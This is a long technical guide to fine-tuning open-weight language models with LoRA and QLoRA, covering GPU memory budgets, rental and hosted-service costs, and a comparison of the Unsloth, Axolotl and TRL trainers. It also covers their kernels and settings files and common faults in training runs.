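If the run still doesn't fit, the remaining option is to lower the limit on text length. On an A100 limited to 40 GB, Inkling 2 Mini peaked at 25.7 GiB with texts of up to 1,024 tokens and 27.9 GiB with 2,048. A lower limit also saves time, but many programs cut off whatever exceeds it, and the answer usually comes last. An example with a 3,000-token document and a 200-token summary would lose the whole summary at a limit of 2,048, so it is better to remove or split such examples beforehand.

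### Moving parts of the model to main memory

A desktop computer often has 32 or 64 GB of main memory, which costs far less than VRAM, but the GPU's connection to it is slow. An RTX 4090 reads its own memory at about 1,000 GB per second and receives data from main memory at around 25 GB per second.

The input embedding table is a good candidate for keeping off the card because the model looks up only the rows it needs. For a text of 2,048 tokens and an embedding width of 5,120, the card receives about 21 MB, while the whole table would take 2.6 GB. Unsloth has an option to do this for Qwen3.8-27B.

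Moving whole layers to main memory saves more GPU memory but takes more time. In one of Unsloth's tests on Inkling 2 Mini, two 16 GB cards each kept 4 of the model's 24 layers and fetched the other 20 from main memory as needed. Each card ran the entire model on its own text of 512 tokens. A step took 16.4 seconds, and memory use peaked at 13.2 GB on the busier card. When Unsloth instead divided the layers between the two cards and kept none in main memory, a step took 9.0 seconds and the peak was 10.8 GB.

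Dividing the layers is clearly better for people with two cards. The slower arrangement is more interesting for people with one, because it suggests that a single 16 GB card could train a 26.4B model whose 4-bit weights alone take 14.4 GB. The training texts would have to be short, and Unsloth did not test that setup.

### A budget for 27B on a 24 GB card

The example model has 27 billion parameters, 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. A rank-16 adapter on all layers has roughly 100 million parameters. The run uses gradient checkpointing and processes one text of up to 2,048 tokens at a time. The second column of figures is for the same run with an 8-bit optimizer, the input embedding kept in main memory and the output scores computed in pieces.

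| Item | Calculation | Checkpointing only | With further savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 24.4 billion × 0.516 bytes | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Output layer | 250,000 × 5,120 × 2 bytes | 2.6 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Input embedding | 250,000 × 5,120 × 2 bytes | 2.6 GB | 0 |
| Adapter, gradients and averages | 100 million × 12 or 6 bytes | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Saved layer inputs | 64 × 2,048 × 5,120 × 2 bytes | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
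| Activations of one layer | Rough estimate | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Output scores and their gradient | 2 × 2,048 × 250,000 × 4 bytes | 4.1 GB | 0.3 GB |
| One expanded matrix | 5,120 × 17,400 × 2 bytes | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| **Total** | | **25.1 GB** | **18.1 GB** |

A "24 GB" card holds 24 GiB, or 25.8 GB, but the driver, the training software and a connected screen can easily use 1 or 2 GB of that. The first version would probably fail, while the second fits with memory left over. Without checkpointing, the 0.5 GB for one layer would become about 32 GB for all 64 layers, more than the other savings combined could offset.

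The second version leaves room for longer texts. At 4,096 tokens, the saved inputs and the activations of one layer double, which brings the total to about 20 GB. At 8,192 tokens, the total would be close to 24 GB, which leaves too little margin.

Unsloth states a minimum of 22 GB for QLoRA on a 27B model, about 4 GB more than this budget. Real programs lose some memory to gaps between stored blocks, and they may keep additional sensitive layers in 16 bits. The measured peak of 21.1 GB for Inkling 2 Mini on a 24 GB card supports the higher figure. The same model used 25.7 GiB on a 96 GB card, so a run may need less memory than it uses on a large card, especially if someone has tuned the settings for a smaller one.

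### What fits on which card

Unsloth lists the minimum memory needed for models from 3B to 405B. The table shows the largest of these models that fits on each size of card, with its minimum in brackets.

| Card memory | QLoRA | 16-bit LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 9B (6.5 GB) | None with room to spare |
| 16 GB | 14B (8.5 GB) | 3B (8 GB) |
| 24 GB | 27B (22 GB) | 8B (22 GB) |
| 32 GB | 32B (26 GB) | 11B (29 GB) |
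| 48 GB | 70B (41 GB) | 14B (33 GB) |

An 11B model needs 7.5 GB with QLoRA and might run on an 8 GB card that isn't also driving a screen. An 8B model needs 6 GB, so it is a safer choice for the smallest cards. A 40B model needs 30 GB and could fit on a 32 GB card with short texts.

Unsloth calls these figures absolute minimums, and they don't follow a single formula. The requirement rises by 13.5 GB between 14B and 27B, although the additional weights take less than 7 GB in 4 bits. Unsloth listed the same numbers in November 2025, so they predate Qwen3.8 and Inkling 2 Mini. Spheron's estimates for small models are higher, at 8 GB for 7B and 14 GB for 14B, mostly because Spheron allows 4 to 5 GB for activations. These estimates assume a rank-64 adapter and texts of 512 tokens. A 7B model may therefore not fit on an 8 GB card, despite the lower figure in the table, but a 14B model fits on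 16 GB by both estimates.

Unsloth lists 64 GB for 16-bit LoRA on a 27B model, and that is the number to plan with rather than the figure in its Qwen3.8 guide.

The largest open-weight models are far out of reach. Inkling, which Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes as an open model with about a trillion parameters, has 975 billion according to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. In 4 bits, the weights alone would take

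975 billion × 0.5 bytes = 488 GB

With the scales, this comes to about 500 GB before any training begins, or the memory of sixteen RTX 5090s. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 GB.

### How long 3,000 examples take

Unsloth's step times for Inkling 2 Mini make it possible to estimate a typical small project. At four examples per step, one pass through 3,000 examples takes 750 steps. (Unsloth's sample script loads 3,000 examples but stops after 30 steps, by which point the model has seen 120 of them. Anyone who copies it for a real run has to remove that limit.)

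Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists that company's rates for November 2026, and Spheron lists its own for the same month. At those prices, the run costs:

| Hardware | Longest text | Time per step | Total time | Cost at Runpod | Cost at Spheron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 2,048 tokens | 9.09 s | 1.9 hours | $3.96 | $2.71 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | 1,024 tokens | 2.94 s | 37 minutes | $1.65 | $0.68 |
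| Two T4s on Kaggle | 1,024 tokens | 27 s | 5.6 hours | Free | Free |

Runpod charges more per hour for the RTX PRO 6000 than for the A100 ($2.69 against $2.09), but the job costs less on the RTX PRO 6000, partly because that run used shorter texts. If doubling their length doubled the time, the run would cost $3.30, still slightly less than on the A100. Kaggle's free 30 hours are enough for five such runs.

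None of these is a gaming card. In another test, Unsloth measured 5.0 seconds per step on an L4, a 24 GB data-centre card that is much slower than an RTX 4090. At that speed, 750 steps take just over an hour, though the training texts in the test were probably short. Runpod rents a 4090 for $0.89 an hour, so the same work should cost about a dollar or less.

Qwen3.8-27B would take longer, because it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. The forward pass, the recomputation and the backward pass each need about two operations per parameter, for a total of about 160 billion operations per token. If all 3,000 texts were 2,048 tokens long, the run would need about 10¹⁸ operations. A 4090 can in theory perform 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second and might reach 40% of that in practice, so the run would take a little over four hours, plus the time for expanding weights. Five hours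 at Runpod's rate would cost $4.45.

Two or three trial runs to choose a learning rate, plus the hours spent downloading the model and fixing errors, can easily cost more than the final run. Storage can too. Runpod charges $0.20 per gigabyte per month for a disk attached to a stopped machine, so 100 GB of forgotten files cost $20 a month.

### Rental prices

The same card can cost several times as much at one company as at another. For an older A100 with 40 GB, Thunder Compute, itself a GPU rental company, listed rates in November 2026 from $0.59 an hour on the Vast.ai marketplace to $3.67 at Google Cloud. Marketplaces are cheap because many independent owners compete to rent out their machines. Lium's *Rent RTX 4090 GPUs by the Hour* listed 4090s at $0.26 to $0.60 an hour in September. In May, according to Vast.ai's *Instant GPUs. Transparent Pricing*, a quarter of its 4090 offers were at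 or below $0.29 an hour, and a quarter of its 5090 offers were at or below $0.37. Marketplaces are a poor choice for confidential training data because a stranger owns the machine, but the savings make them attractive for public data.

Vast.ai's *GPU Pricing* also advertises machines for less than half the usual price, but the marketplace may take them back at any time. An adapter file is small, so a program can save the adapter and optimizer state every few minutes and resume on another machine with little lost work.

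Rental prices have risen as well as fallen. The 2023 contest organisers assumed $0.35 an hour for a 4090, and Runpod now charges two and a half times as much. Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) recorded Runpod's price for one version of the H100 as $2.99 in July, and by November it had risen to $4.39. Over the same months, Spheron lowered its price for an RTX 5090 from $0.92 to $0.78. It makes sense to compare prices on the day of the run.

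Cards with more memory cost little more to rent. Runpod charges $0.59 an hour for an A40, an older 48 GB card, which is less than it charges for a 24 GB 4090. The A40 is slower, but it can hold a 70B model in 4 bits. The 24 GB limit therefore matters most to people who want to use the card they already have. For everyone else, renting a larger card for an afternoon may be better than moving layers to main memory, which slows training.

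### Buying a card and paying for electricity

*How to Rent RTX 4090 in the Cloud [2026 Guide]*, an anonymous web guide from February 2026, puts the price of a 4090 at $1,600 or more. This is weak evidence, and $1,600 is roughly the card's launch price in 2022, so a buyer may well pay more. It is still useful for a rough comparison. Suppose the card draws 400 watts and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour:

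0.4 kW × $0.20 = $0.08 per hour

Owning the card then saves $0.81 an hour compared with Runpod, so the purchase pays off after about 2,000 hours. Someone who trains for five hours a week would need more than seven years to reach that total. At Lium's lowest price of $0.26 an hour, the card would have to run continuously for a year to pay off. These figures exclude the rest of the computer and the card's resale value, but they suggest that buying a card only for occasional fine-tuning is hard to justify.

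Someone who already owns a gaming card pays only for electricity, about 40 cents for a five-hour run, and keeps their training data at home. An H100 is far more expensive than a gaming card, at $25,000 to $35,000 without a server in July 2026, according to Spheron.

### What the memory savings cost in energy

*Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (Akhmetzhanov and Park, 2026) measures the time and energy that LoRA and QLoRA use on a single RTX 4090. In one experiment, they trained TinyLlama, a 1.1B-parameter model, to recognise whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, using batches of 32 texts of at most 128 tokens each.

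| TinyLlama | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 16.5 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Training time | 19 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Average power | 261 W | 285 W |
| Energy | 84 Wh | 147 Wh |
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 95.2% |

QLoRA used a quarter of the memory but 62% more time and 76% more energy. Similarly, for a 1.7B Qwen3 model, memory fell from 24.0 to 7.8 GB while energy rose from 129 to 214 Wh.

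Much of the additional time that Akhmetzhanov and Park attribute to decompression may have come from gradient checkpointing. TinyLlama's 16-bit weights take only 2.2 GB, so storing them in 4 bits can save at most about 1.6 GB of the 12.3 GB difference. Most of the rest was probably activations, which take up less memory with checkpointing. The standard Hugging Face function that prepares a 4-bit model for training turns checkpointing on by default. If it was on in this test, someone training a small model could keep the weights in 16 bits, turn on checkpointing and get most of the memory saving without any decompression.

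The electricity cost is trivial in either case. The additional 64 Wh cost just over one cent at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Energy use matters more on a laptop battery or for someone who trains thousands of adapters.

### Hosted training services

Hosted services usually charge by the token. In November 2026, Thinking Machines charged these prices for LoRA training. The last column assumes 3,000 examples of 2,048 tokens, or 6.1 million tokens in total:

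| Model | Total parameters | Price per million training tokens | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | $0.44 | $2.70 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B | $1.50 | $9.22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | $4.103 | $25.21 |
| Inkling | 975B | $5.61 | $34.47 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | $32.00 | $196.61 |

For Qwen3.8-27B, this is more than five times the estimated cost of renting a 4090. Huynh calculates that Thinking Machines' service costs two to four times as much as the bare GPU time for small models (*Tinker Model Pricing*, 2026). Huynh writes for Beam, a competing cloud company, but the service costs more than renting a GPU in both estimates. The customer pays more to avoid setting up software and dealing with memory errors.

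Thinking Machines' service is better value for large mixture-of-experts models, because it prices them by the parameters they use for each token. Inkling 2 Small has 22 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, but it uses only 17 billion per token and costs about a third as much to train. For $34, a customer can train an adapter for the trillion-parameter Inkling, which would not fit on any single card that Runpod rents. Reinforcement learning costs more because the service also charges for the answers the model generates.

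Billing rules can greatly affect the total cost. Together AI charges at least $4 for most jobs and counts validation tokens as well as training tokens. It normally packs several short examples into one text. If the customer turns packing off, the company bills every example at the maximum length, so 3,000 examples of 300 tokens, with a limit of 2,048, count as 6.1 million tokens instead of 0.9 million. Together AI refunds failed jobs in full. Running the finished model on a dedicated server costs extra by the minute until the customer shuts it down, and a few days of this can cost many times as much as the training.

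Customers of a hosted service also depend on which models it offers. Thinking Machines removed all its Llama models from its service in June 2026, so customers could no longer train or run them there. Someone with the weights on a local disk can keep using them indefinitely.

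## Choosing a training program: Unsloth, Axolotl and the alternatives

A training program, or trainer, loads the model and the examples and runs the training steps. Most trainers for a single card rely on the same open-source libraries, so they train the same kind of adapter with the same mathematics. They differ in speed, memory use and how the user enters settings.

### The shared libraries

| Library | What it does |
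|---|---|
| PyTorch | Runs the arithmetic on the GPU and computes the gradients |
| Transformers | Supplies the code for each model family and loads the weights |
| PEFT | Attaches LoRA adapters to the model |
| bitsandbytes | Stores weights in NF4 and provides 8-bit and paged optimizers |
| TRL | Prepares the batches, runs the training steps and saves the result |

PyTorch records every operation in the forward pass and works back through the record to find the gradients. This works for almost any model, but code written for a specific model can be faster. Unsloth replaces parts of the shared libraries with such code. Axolotl mainly lets the user start a training run from a settings file instead of writing a script.

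Unsloth's recipe for Qwen3.8-27B uses TRL's standard trainer and differs from an ordinary TRL script only in the lines that load the model and attach the adapter. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the saved models as fully compatible with Transformers, so people can switch trainers later without losing their work.

### Who makes Unsloth

Daniel Han founded Unsloth in 2023 with his brother Michael. Daniel launched it without outside investors and tried to sell two faster versions, one of which supported several GPUs. The company later announced backing from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, lists Unsloth among its companies.

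Unsloth's core package is free under the Apache 2.0 licence, but some optional parts, including the Studio interface, are under AGPL-3.0. Anyone who modifies those parts and offers them to others over a network must share the modified source code. Neither licence restricts the models that people train.

### Hand-written GPU code

A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. PyTorch usually starts a separate kernel for each operation, and each one reads its inputs from VRAM and writes its result back. *Chronicals* (Nair, 2026), which presents a rival trainer, estimates how much time this takes on an A100. The card can do 156 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to move one byte, but the loss calculation needs only about one operation per byte, so the card mostly waits for data. Starting each kernel takes another 5 to 10 microseconds, which adds 6 to 12 milliseconds to every forward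 pass of a 24-layer model with 50 kernels per layer.

A fused kernel does several operations in one pass. For example, many feed-forward layers apply a simple function to one row of numbers and multiply the result by a second row. If two separate kernels do this, the first reads the first row and writes the intermediate result, and the second reads that result back along with the second row and writes the product. That moves five rows to or from memory. A fused kernel moves only three, because it reads the two original rows and writes the product without storing the intermediate result.

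Unsloth writes its kernels in Triton, a programming language from OpenAI. It merged two kernels that encode token positions, which made that operation 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast. The effect on a whole training run is much smaller. A volunteer's improvement to an earlier version of the same code in March 2024 made training 1% to 2% faster overall.

### Gradients worked out by hand

Han also derived the gradient formulas for LoRA layers by hand, which let him choose the order of the multiplications. In the notation used earlier, the adapter's first matrix L₁ has the gradient Xᵀ G L₂ᵀ. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a 4096 × 4096 layer and rank 16, the two possible orders cost:

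Xᵀ (G L₂ᵀ): 0.27 billion multiplications

(Xᵀ G) L₂ᵀ: 34.6 billion multiplications

Han calls the placement of the brackets critical, but it matters more in expert layers than in ordinary ones. In ordinary layers, PEFT also applies the two small matrices one after the other, so PyTorch already uses the order that requires less computation. Unsloth's advantage there probably comes more from its fused kernels and from overwriting numbers it no longer needs, which saves memory.

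### Computing the loss in pieces

As Hugging Face explains, memory use peaks when the program holds all the output scores at once, which it doesn't need to do. The loss at one position is

log(sum of e^score over the vocabulary) − score of the correct token

and the program can build up the sum from small groups of scores. It keeps the largest score so far, *m*, and a running sum, *s*. For each new group of scores z, it updates them:

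m′ = the larger of m and the highest z

s′ = s · e^(m − m′) + Σ e^(z − m′)

At the end, the loss is m + log s minus the correct token's score. Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 3 and 0, and the program takes them two at a time. After the first pair, m = 2 and s = 1.37, and after the second, m = 3 and s = 1.55. If the third token is the correct one, the loss is 3 + 0.44 − 3 = 0.44, the same as computing it from all four scores at once.

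In the backward pass, the gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, so the program can recompute a group of scores, use it and discard it. For eight texts of 1,024 tokens and Qwen2.5's vocabulary of 151,936, Nair calculates that processing 4,096 vocabulary entries at a time reduces the memory for scores from 5 GB to 135 MB.

Unsloth's *500K Context Length Fine-tuning* reports that one of the company's techniques cuts memory use by 60% and allows texts 3.2 times as long. Together with other savings, it raised the maximum text length for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 80,000 to 500,000 tokens on one 80 GB card. LinkedIn's *Liger Kernel*, a free set of Triton kernels that Axolotl can use, includes a similar technique.

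### Packing short examples

A batch is normally a rectangle of numbers, so the program pads short texts to the length of the longest. Four texts of 2,000, 200, 200 and 200 tokens take up 8,000 positions, of which only 2,600 hold real text. Packing puts the texts end to end in one row instead. The attention layers must then keep tokens from attending to other texts, and position numbers must restart at the beginning of each text.

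If a fraction p of the texts have length L and the rest have length S, and every batch contains a long one, removing the padding makes training faster by up to

L / (p · L + (1 − p) · S)

If L = 2,000, S = 200 and a fifth of the texts are long, this gives 3.6. Unsloth's figure of 5 for the same proportions holds only if the short texts have almost no length.

Many home users will see a smaller benefit because they train with a batch size of one, and a batch of one text has no padding. In Unsloth's tests on the Alpaca examples, padding approached half of all tokens only at a batch size of 8. Packing can still help at a batch size of one by filling each row with several short texts.

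Packing also puts more examples into each update, which has the effect of a much larger batch and may require a new learning rate. In one of Unsloth's runs, 500 steps covered nearly 40% of the dataset with packing and less than 5% without it, so each update used at least eight times as many examples. Unsloth packs examples only if the user requests it, but it automatically removes padding, which doesn't change the loss.

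Unsloth (2026) worked with NVIDIA to speed up training further. Storing the record of where each packed example begins made training 14.3% faster, and transferring saved activations while the card is computing added 8%. The two gains compound to about 23%, close to the headline figure of 25%.

### Adapters on expert layers

Besides compressing the experts to 4 bits, Unsloth changes how their adapters work. According to Unsloth, the usual method in Transformers and PEFT is to multiply out every expert's adapter and add the result to that expert's weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, each with matrices of 2,048 × 768, so one set of corrections contains

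128 × 2,048 × 768 = 201 million numbers, or 0.4 GB in 16 bits

Unsloth instead passes each token through the two small matrices of only the eight experts that the model selects for it. For 2,048 tokens at rank 64, the intermediate results come to

8 × 2,048 × (64 + 768) = 13.6 million numbers, or 27 MB

The arithmetic this method needs grows with the length of the text, while the arithmetic for multiplying out the adapters stays fixed. Unsloth estimates that its method needs less arithmetic up to about 16,000 tokens, but its own formula gives about 9,000 for this model. Measured speeds on Qwen3-30B-A3B fit the pattern. Unsloth was 1.7 times as fast as the standard libraries with texts of 1,024 tokens and 1.1 times as fast with 16,384.

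### The November 2026 benchmark

Unsloth added fine-tuning for Inkling in a release dated 23 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes*. In its guide to Inkling 2 Mini, Unsloth uses its own benchmark to compare its program with the standard combination of Transformers, PEFT and TRL. Both setups trained on the same tokens, one example at a time with four examples per update, using rank-16 adapters on the attention layers and the experts and an 8-bit optimizer. The times are medians over steps 6 to 25 in two or three runs.

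| Card and longest text | Unsloth, time per step | Standard libraries, time per step | Unsloth, peak memory | Standard libraries, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB, 2,048 tokens | 9.09 s | 16.49 s | 29.4 GiB | 58.3 GiB |
| RTX PRO 6000, 1,024 tokens | 2.94 s | 9.09 s | 25.7 GiB | 55.4 GiB |

Unsloth was 1.8 times as fast on the A100 and 3.1 times as fast on the RTX PRO 6000. The two tests differed in both card and text length, so it's unclear which made the larger difference.

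The memory saving comes entirely from storing the experts in 4 bits. The standard libraries left them in 16 bits, so the model took 33.3 GiB more memory right after loading. Peak memory on the A100 was only 28.9 GiB higher, which means Unsloth used 4.4 GiB more for everything other than the stored model. Axolotl can also compress experts, so its memory use would probably be much closer to Unsloth's. The speed result is stronger evidence for Unsloth, because it was faster even though it had to decompress the experts and the standard libraries did not.

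For a 750-step run on the A100, the faster program saves about an hour and a half, or $3 at Runpod's price. The memory saving is more valuable because the model couldn't be trained on a 24 GB card without it.

### What others have measured

Few outside tests exist, and none settles the question for a 27B model on a gaming card. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper about a language model for statistics, reports that in preliminary tests Unsloth was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard trainer and used 20% to 30% less memory. Red Hat, which uses Unsloth in its own training product, cites twice the speed and 70% less memory but doesn't describe a test. Its memory comparison is with full fine-tuning, so much of that saving comes from LoRA itself.

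Nair's results are less favourable to Unsloth. On a 0.5B Qwen model, Chronicals processed 41,184 tokens per second in full fine-tuning, against 11,736 for Unsloth. But Nair wrote Chronicals, and some of the figures look odd. Unsloth's LoRA run processed only 2,857 tokens per second, about a quarter of its speed in full fine-tuning, although LoRA needs less arithmetic. The separate gains that Nair lists for Chronicals multiply to 5.1, not the 3.51 he reports. Results from a model this small are also a poor guide to the speed of a 27B one, because starting kernels takes up a larger share of each step in the small model.

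Nair also found that Unsloth reached 46,000 tokens per second in one configuration only because the gradients were exactly zero, so the model wasn't learning. Training logs usually include the size of the gradient, and if it stays at zero, the speed figure is meaningless.

Unsloth now claims smaller speedups than it did at its 2023 launch, when it advertised training 30 times faster, with the largest gains in tests on two GPUs. Its current list of notebooks gives a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for each model. Users can reasonably expect a gain of that size over plain TRL on an ordinary model.

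### Training without code

Unsloth Desktop is an app for Windows, macOS and Linux. To train Qwen3.8-27B, the user opens the training tab, searches for the model, chooses a dataset and adjusts the settings. The app plots the loss during the run and saves the result automatically. A compare mode shows the original and fine-tuned models' answers side by side. The app can also build a dataset from PDF files, spreadsheets and Word documents.

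The app requires no programming, but the user still has to choose the examples, rank and learning rate. It works well for a first project. For repeated experiments, a script or settings file makes it easier to see what changed between runs.

### Axolotl's settings file

Lian first published Axolotl through an online group called the OpenAccess AI Collective. It is now a project with many contributors, free under Apache 2.0. As Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework* describes, one file in a simple text format called YAML can control every stage, from preparing the data to running the finished model. A file for a small QLoRA project might look like this, with an explanation after each # sign:

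```yaml
base_model: Qwen/Qwen3-8B        # model to download from Hugging Face
load_in_4bit: true               # store the frozen weights in 4 bits
adapter: qlora                   # train an adapter on top of them
lora_r: 16                       # the adapter's rank
lora_alpha: 32                   # the constant alpha
lora_target_linear: true         # put adapters on all linear layers
datasets:                        # list of example files
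  - path: train.jsonl            # the file to read
    ds_type: json                # its format
    type: chat_template          # add the model's own turn markers
sequence_len: 2048               # longest text, in tokens
sample_packing: false            # keep examples in separate rows
micro_batch_size: 1              # examples on the card at once
gradient_accumulation_steps: 4   # examples per update, at batch size 1
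gradient_checkpointing: true     # recompute activations to save memory
optimizer: adamw_bnb_8bit        # Adam with 8-bit averages
learning_rate: 0.0002            # step size
num_epochs: 1                    # passes through the data
bf16: true                       # do the arithmetic in 16 bits
output_dir: ./my-adapter         # where to save the adapter
```

Each line of `train.jsonl` holds one conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and text. The command `axolotl train config.yml` starts the run.

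To compare three learning rates, the user makes three copies of the file and changes one line in each. Anyone who publishes an adapter can publish the file with it, so that others can see the rank, text length and batch size without reading a program. However, the file doesn't record library versions, and library changes broke many submissions to the 2023 contest. Saving the version numbers with the settings, or using Axolotl's Docker image, which bundles the libraries, avoids much of this trouble.

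Axolotl has more demanding requirements than Unsloth. Version 0.21.1, from October 2026, needs a recent PyTorch. Its 16-bit format and fast attention also need an NVIDIA card of the RTX 30 generation or later, and Kaggle's free T4 cards are older than that. Axolotl sends usage statistics to its developers unless the user turns this off. They say the statistics never include personal data or file paths.

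### Several cards

Axolotl's main advantage is that it offers several ways to divide a model among GPUs. The most useful for QLoRA is sharding, in which each card stores part of the weights and fetches the rest as needed. Two 24 GB cards would each hold 17.5 GB of a 70B model's 4-bit weights and have a few gigabytes left for training. Since September 2026, Axolotl has been able to prepare the weights in main memory, so no card has to hold a full copy while the model loads. Other options divide the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, or a single long text, among the cards.

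Most of Axolotl's other releases in 2026 also focused on large models. In July it added adapter training on experts stored in NVFP4, and in October it added support for Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, with ready-made QLoRA settings. The June release can send a run to a hosted service that uses the same interface as Thinking Machines' Tinker, so a user can start on a home computer and move to rented hardware with the same settings file.

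Unsloth now supports several cards too, and its Kaggle notebook splits Inkling 2 Mini across two. Either program may be enough for two cards in one computer. Axolotl has more features for a whole server or a group of servers.

### TRL, LLaMA-Factory and torchtune

Plain TRL is the slowest of the main choices in most published comparisons, but it is the easiest to modify. A researcher who wants a new loss function can override one part of the trainer in Python without checking whether a fused kernel has combined that part with another. Hugging Face's example script for Unsloth has a mild form of this problem. It sets LoRA dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, to zero because Unsloth has optimised only that case.

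LLaMA-Factory is a good open-source alternative for people who want both a browser interface and a record of their settings, which it keeps in a file like Axolotl's. It can also use Unsloth's code to speed up training.

Meta's torchtune instead offered short training scripts in plain PyTorch that users could read from top to bottom. *torchtune* (2026) criticises Unsloth for putting speed ahead of a transparent training loop, and Axolotl for inheriting the complexity of the libraries beneath it. Both criticisms are fair, but Meta wound down development of torchtune in 2025 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Its scripts are still useful for learning how training works, but they are a poor basis for training new models.

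### AMD, Intel and Apple hardware

NVIDIA cards remain the safest choice because most of these libraries appeared first for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing. AMD's guide to Unsloth describes an installer that automatically selects the versions of PyTorch, bitsandbytes and Triton for ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA. The guide recommends Linux for the broadest support. Axolotl lists AMD cards as supported, and Liger Kernel has worked on them since November 2024.

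Intel support is more limited. Unsloth has an installation guide for Intel GPUs, but Axolotl's requirements mention only NVIDIA and AMD. Unsloth's documentation is also inconsistent about which cards its app supports. The project's front page lists NVIDIA, AMD and Intel together, while the Qwen3.8 guide says the app trains on NVIDIA cards, with support for the others due "this month". Owners of AMD or Intel cards should test the app with a ten-step run on a small model before planning a project around it.

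On a Mac, training programs usually use MLX, Apple's own library, instead of PyTorch and bitsandbytes. The companion package MLX-LM can train LoRA adapters on 4-bit models from the command line. The GPU in a recent Mac shares the computer's main memory, so a Mac with 64 GB can hold models that don't fit on a gaming card, but it usually trains more slowly. Unsloth's release notes from May 2026 list an MLX training tab for its Studio interface, although the later guide still describes support as coming in the future.

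### Which program to use

| Need | Good first choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One NVIDIA card | Unsloth | Memory decides which models fit, and its recipes target small cards |
| Several cards | Axolotl | It offers more ways to divide the model and the text |
| No code | Unsloth Desktop | It covers the job from choosing a dataset to comparing answers |
| A new model on release day | Whichever program lists that model | Support depends on the model's design |
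| A change to the training method | Plain TRL | Its code is easier to replace piece by piece |

New models sometimes reuse an older model's architecture. Qwen3.8-27B uses the same architecture code as Qwen3.5, which Axolotl has supported since March 2026, so Axolotl may need little or no new code to train it. Inkling 2 Mini needed special handling because of its repeated layers and sensitive gates. For a model like that, waiting a few days for a tested recipe is usually better than training it with a general script.

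## Running the training, checking the result and exporting it

Unsloth publishes a short recipe for training Qwen3.8-27B with QLoRA on a 24 GB card. Apart from the model and the data file, these are its main settings:

| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and alpha | 16 and 16 | Set the adapter's size and the factor α/r, here 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | Sets the size of each update |
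| Warm-up | 10 steps | Raises the learning rate gradually from zero |
| Batch size and accumulation | 1 and 4 | Put one example on the card at a time and update the adapter after every four |
| Optimizer | 8-bit Adam | Stores Adam's averages in 8 bits |
| Longest text | 2,048 tokens | Limits the memory for activations |
| Length of the run | 100 steps | Ends training after 400 examples |
| Random seed | 3407 | Makes the run repeatable |

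A hundred steps are enough for a trial. For one pass through 3,000 examples, the user would raise that limit to 750 steps. Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide* recommends a warm-up of 5% to 10% of the run, or about 40 to 75 of those steps. The warm-up helps because Adam's running averages are based on very few batches at the start. After the warm-up, Hugging Face's trainer by default lowers the learning rate linearly to zero at the last step, so the length of the run also affects how quickly the learning rate falls.

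The learning rate and batch size are worth questioning. Dettmers and colleagues halved their learning rate for the 33B and 65B models, so 0.0001 is a sensible second rate to try on a 27B model. Unsloth recommends 16 examples per update in its guide, not 4. Larger batches give smoother updates but fewer of them, in this case 188 instead of 750.

### What the loss should look like

A new adapter has no effect, so the first loss is the unmodified model's loss on the user's data. For ordinary chat data, it is normally between about 0.4 and 1.2, which means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 30% to 67%. If it is far higher, the cause must be the data, the template or the way the program loaded the model, because training has not changed anything yet.

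Unsloth tells users that the loss "should be steadily decreasing", but individual readings will fluctuate because each comes from only four examples, and some are harder than others. An average over 20 to 50 steps shows the trend better. The average often drops quickly while the model learns the format and style, then flattens.

In the first pass through the data, every example is new to the model, so the training loss is a fair measure of how well the model handles new text. From the second pass on, the training loss also reflects how much the model has memorized, so the user needs to measure the loss on examples that the model never trains on.

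### Common faults

| Sign | Likely cause | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or endless replies | Wrong chat template or a missing end marker | Use the model's own template and end marker, in training and afterwards |
| Unusually high first loss, or replies that continue with a user's turn | Loss counted on the prompt | Mask everything outside the model's replies |
| Loss of zero or "NaN" (not a number) from the start | A mask that covers every token, or markers the model never learned | Correct the markers |
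| Loss that jumps and stays high, or a sudden loss of old skills | Learning rate too high | Halve the rate and start again |
| Training loss that falls while held-out loss rises | Too many passes over few examples | Go back to the point with the lowest held-out loss |
| Out-of-memory error | Texts too long for the card | Lower the length limit and keep the batch size at 1 |

Template faults are easy to make because several programs handle the markers. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (Han, 2024) describes some that affected Llama 3. If the chat template and the tokenizer both add a start marker, the duplicate lowers accuracy. A base model's vocabulary may contain chat markers that the model was never trained on, and using them can produce NaN gradients. The loss excludes the padding token, so if the same token also serves as the end marker, the model never learns to stop.

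The user can catch most of these faults before the run by printing one finished training text token by token, with the mask beside it. The text should contain only one start marker, and the part counted in the loss should run from the first word of the reply through the end marker.

A training run may go well for two hours and then run out of memory on the longest example in the file, so putting the longest examples in a short trial run first saves time.

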